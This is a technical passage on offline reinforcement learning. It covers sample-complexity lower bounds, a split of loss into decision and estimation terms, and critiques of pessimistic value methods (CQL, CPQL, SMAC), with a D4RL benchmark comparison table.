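The learner can identify the better first action in two ways. The first is to detect the difference $\Delta$ in the rewards, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records. The second is to find a middle state that appears in both first-step and second-step records, as in the earlier example of over-coverage. With $S$ states, that takes about $\sqrt{S}$ records. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ requires a number of records on the order of

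$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\Big\{\sqrt{S},\; \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

Both terms can be as large as we like. With a trillion states and $\Delta = 0.001$, each is about a million. A longer version of the construction extends the result to logs of complete runs, where the number can grow exponentially with run length.

This does not contradict the theorem of Xie and colleagues. The policy that takes $u$ and then plays safe gives every middle state a value of 0 or 1, depending on its group. A class containing the Q-functions of all policies would therefore need a function for every possible division of the middle states into groups. The logarithm of the number of functions grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the number of records needed for the theorem's guarantee.

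### Separating estimation from decision

Liu, Snyder and Wei conclude that offline learning poses two problems, and they bound the loss by a sum with one part for each:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \text{decision complexity} + \lambda \times \text{estimation error}.$$

The estimation error measures how far the functions not ruled out by the data violate the Bellman optimality equation along the best policy's path. The decision complexity measures how badly the best available choice can turn out in the environments those functions allow. The weight $\lambda$ is a parameter of the method. In the construction above, completeness and coverage make the estimation error small, but the decision complexity stays large.

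For each environment that remains possible, their method computes the regret and subtracts $\lambda$ times a measure of how strongly the surviving functions disagree with that environment along the path of its best policy. It then chooses the policy that minimises the largest result. In the running example, only the environments where $x$ is best receive a deduction, because their best policy depends on a pair with no records. With $\lambda = 0$ the method would use $x$ for 38 percent of members, and with a large enough $\lambda$ it uses $y$ for everyone. Changing $\lambda$ therefore moves the recommendation between the two criteria.

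They also criticise a common shortcut. A class that contains only candidates for $Q^*$ doesn't give the value of an arbitrary policy, so some methods pick the function whose best action at the start has the lowest value, then follow that function's preferred actions. Suppose two functions remain. The first gives action $a$ a value of 1 and action $b$ a value of 0, and the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The shortcut picks the second function and therefore $b$, which loses 1 if the first function is right, while choosing $a$ loses at most 0.02 under either function.

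Learning becomes possible again if extra conditions limit both parts. Any one of three conditions limits the decision complexity:

- The best action in every state beats the second best by at least a gap $\Delta$. The loss is then at most about $2H/\Delta$ times the square root of the estimation error, where $H$ is the number of steps and the analyst has chosen $\lambda$ well.
- With continuous actions, the value falls off quickly enough as the action moves away from the best one.
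- The objective itself rewards staying close to a reference policy. The number of records then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where an earlier analysis needed $1/\varepsilon^4$.

Any of three conditions can handle the estimation error. The first is Bellman completeness. The second is that another function class contains the ratio of the best policy's occupancy to the data distribution. The third is that the Bellman errors have a low-dimensional structure and the data come in independent pairs from the same policy. Each of these conditions works with any of the three conditions for the decision, which gives nine combinations, seven of them new.

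Each condition has a drawback. The gap condition fails when two actions have nearly equal values, which is common in practice. Rewarding closeness to a reference policy changes the objective, and the bound gets worse as that reward gets weaker.

### Is pessimism too cautious?

The main complaint about pessimistic methods is that they are too cautious. Chen and Chen (2025) argue in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods such as CQL underestimate values so much that the policy learns from inaccurate estimates. They prove for their own method that a stronger constraint widens the gap between learned and true values. Their method uses a milder correction that pulls each target towards the current estimate for the policy's own action and subtracts a penalty for departing from the logged action. It outperformed several established methods on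 simulated robots.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*. They instead move the estimated value of an unlogged action towards that of a logged neighbour if the action lies between logged actions or close to them. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. Their argument requires the true values to change smoothly with the action, which a smooth network does not guarantee. For example, a slightly different torque can make a walking robot fall. The method does not help in the running example, because $y$ is the only logged action in B and "send" is not a small change from "hold".

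Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, keeps the CQL penalty but computes the target from several consecutive logged steps. The fitted values are then those of a policy that follows the log with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. (This $\lambda$ is a mixing probability, not the weight in the previous part.) If $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the learned policy always takes $x$, the resulting policy takes $x$ half the time, and its value lies between 2.88 and 9.35. This range is narrower than 1.82 to 10, but it is for a different policy. CPQL needs a smaller penalty than CQL and is less sensitive to $\alpha$.

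They compared it with earlier methods on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for simulated tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table gives averages over the datasets in each group.

| Method | Walking and running robots (15 datasets) | Robot hand (8 datasets) | Mazes (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the logged actions | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
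| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

Methods have improved a lot relative to copying since 2019, but the gains depend on the task and the data. On hopping-robot data from an agent midway through training, copying scored 16.6, CQL 88.7 and CPQL 103.0. In the four larger mazes, copying scored zero, while IQL scored between 39.6 and 71.2. On expert data, copying scored between 92 and 108, almost as well as any other method. No method did well on the robot hand, where CQL did no better than copying. The researchers warn that using several logged steps can hurt when the data are poor.

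These scores come from running the learned policies in the simulator, so someone with only a log could not compute them. They show that cautious methods often find good policies, but not that the fitted values are accurate.

A related complaint is that the proofs concern algorithms that nobody runs. Bellman-consistent pessimism in its original form requires too much computation to be practical, and the original analysis of CQL covers only the tabular case. Liu, Snyder and Wei partly address this complaint with the first guarantee for CQL with general function classes, which applies to objectives that reward closeness to a reference policy. The guarantee assumes completeness and coverage of the best policy, and an analyst can't confirm either from the log.

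Pessimistic values can also cause trouble once new data arrive. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) found that policies trained offline often get worse at first when training continues with live interaction. Enlarging the dataset did not help, even when it was big enough to learn an optimal policy. There was often a stretch of poor performance on the straight line between the network weights before and after live training, and the initial drops occurred in the tasks that had such a stretch.

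Their remedy is a form of pessimism that trains the values to slope upwards toward actions common in successful logged runs, instead of lowering the values of all unlogged actions. The drop disappeared in all six tasks they tried. In four of them, the method lost 34 to 58 percent less return during live training than the best alternative.
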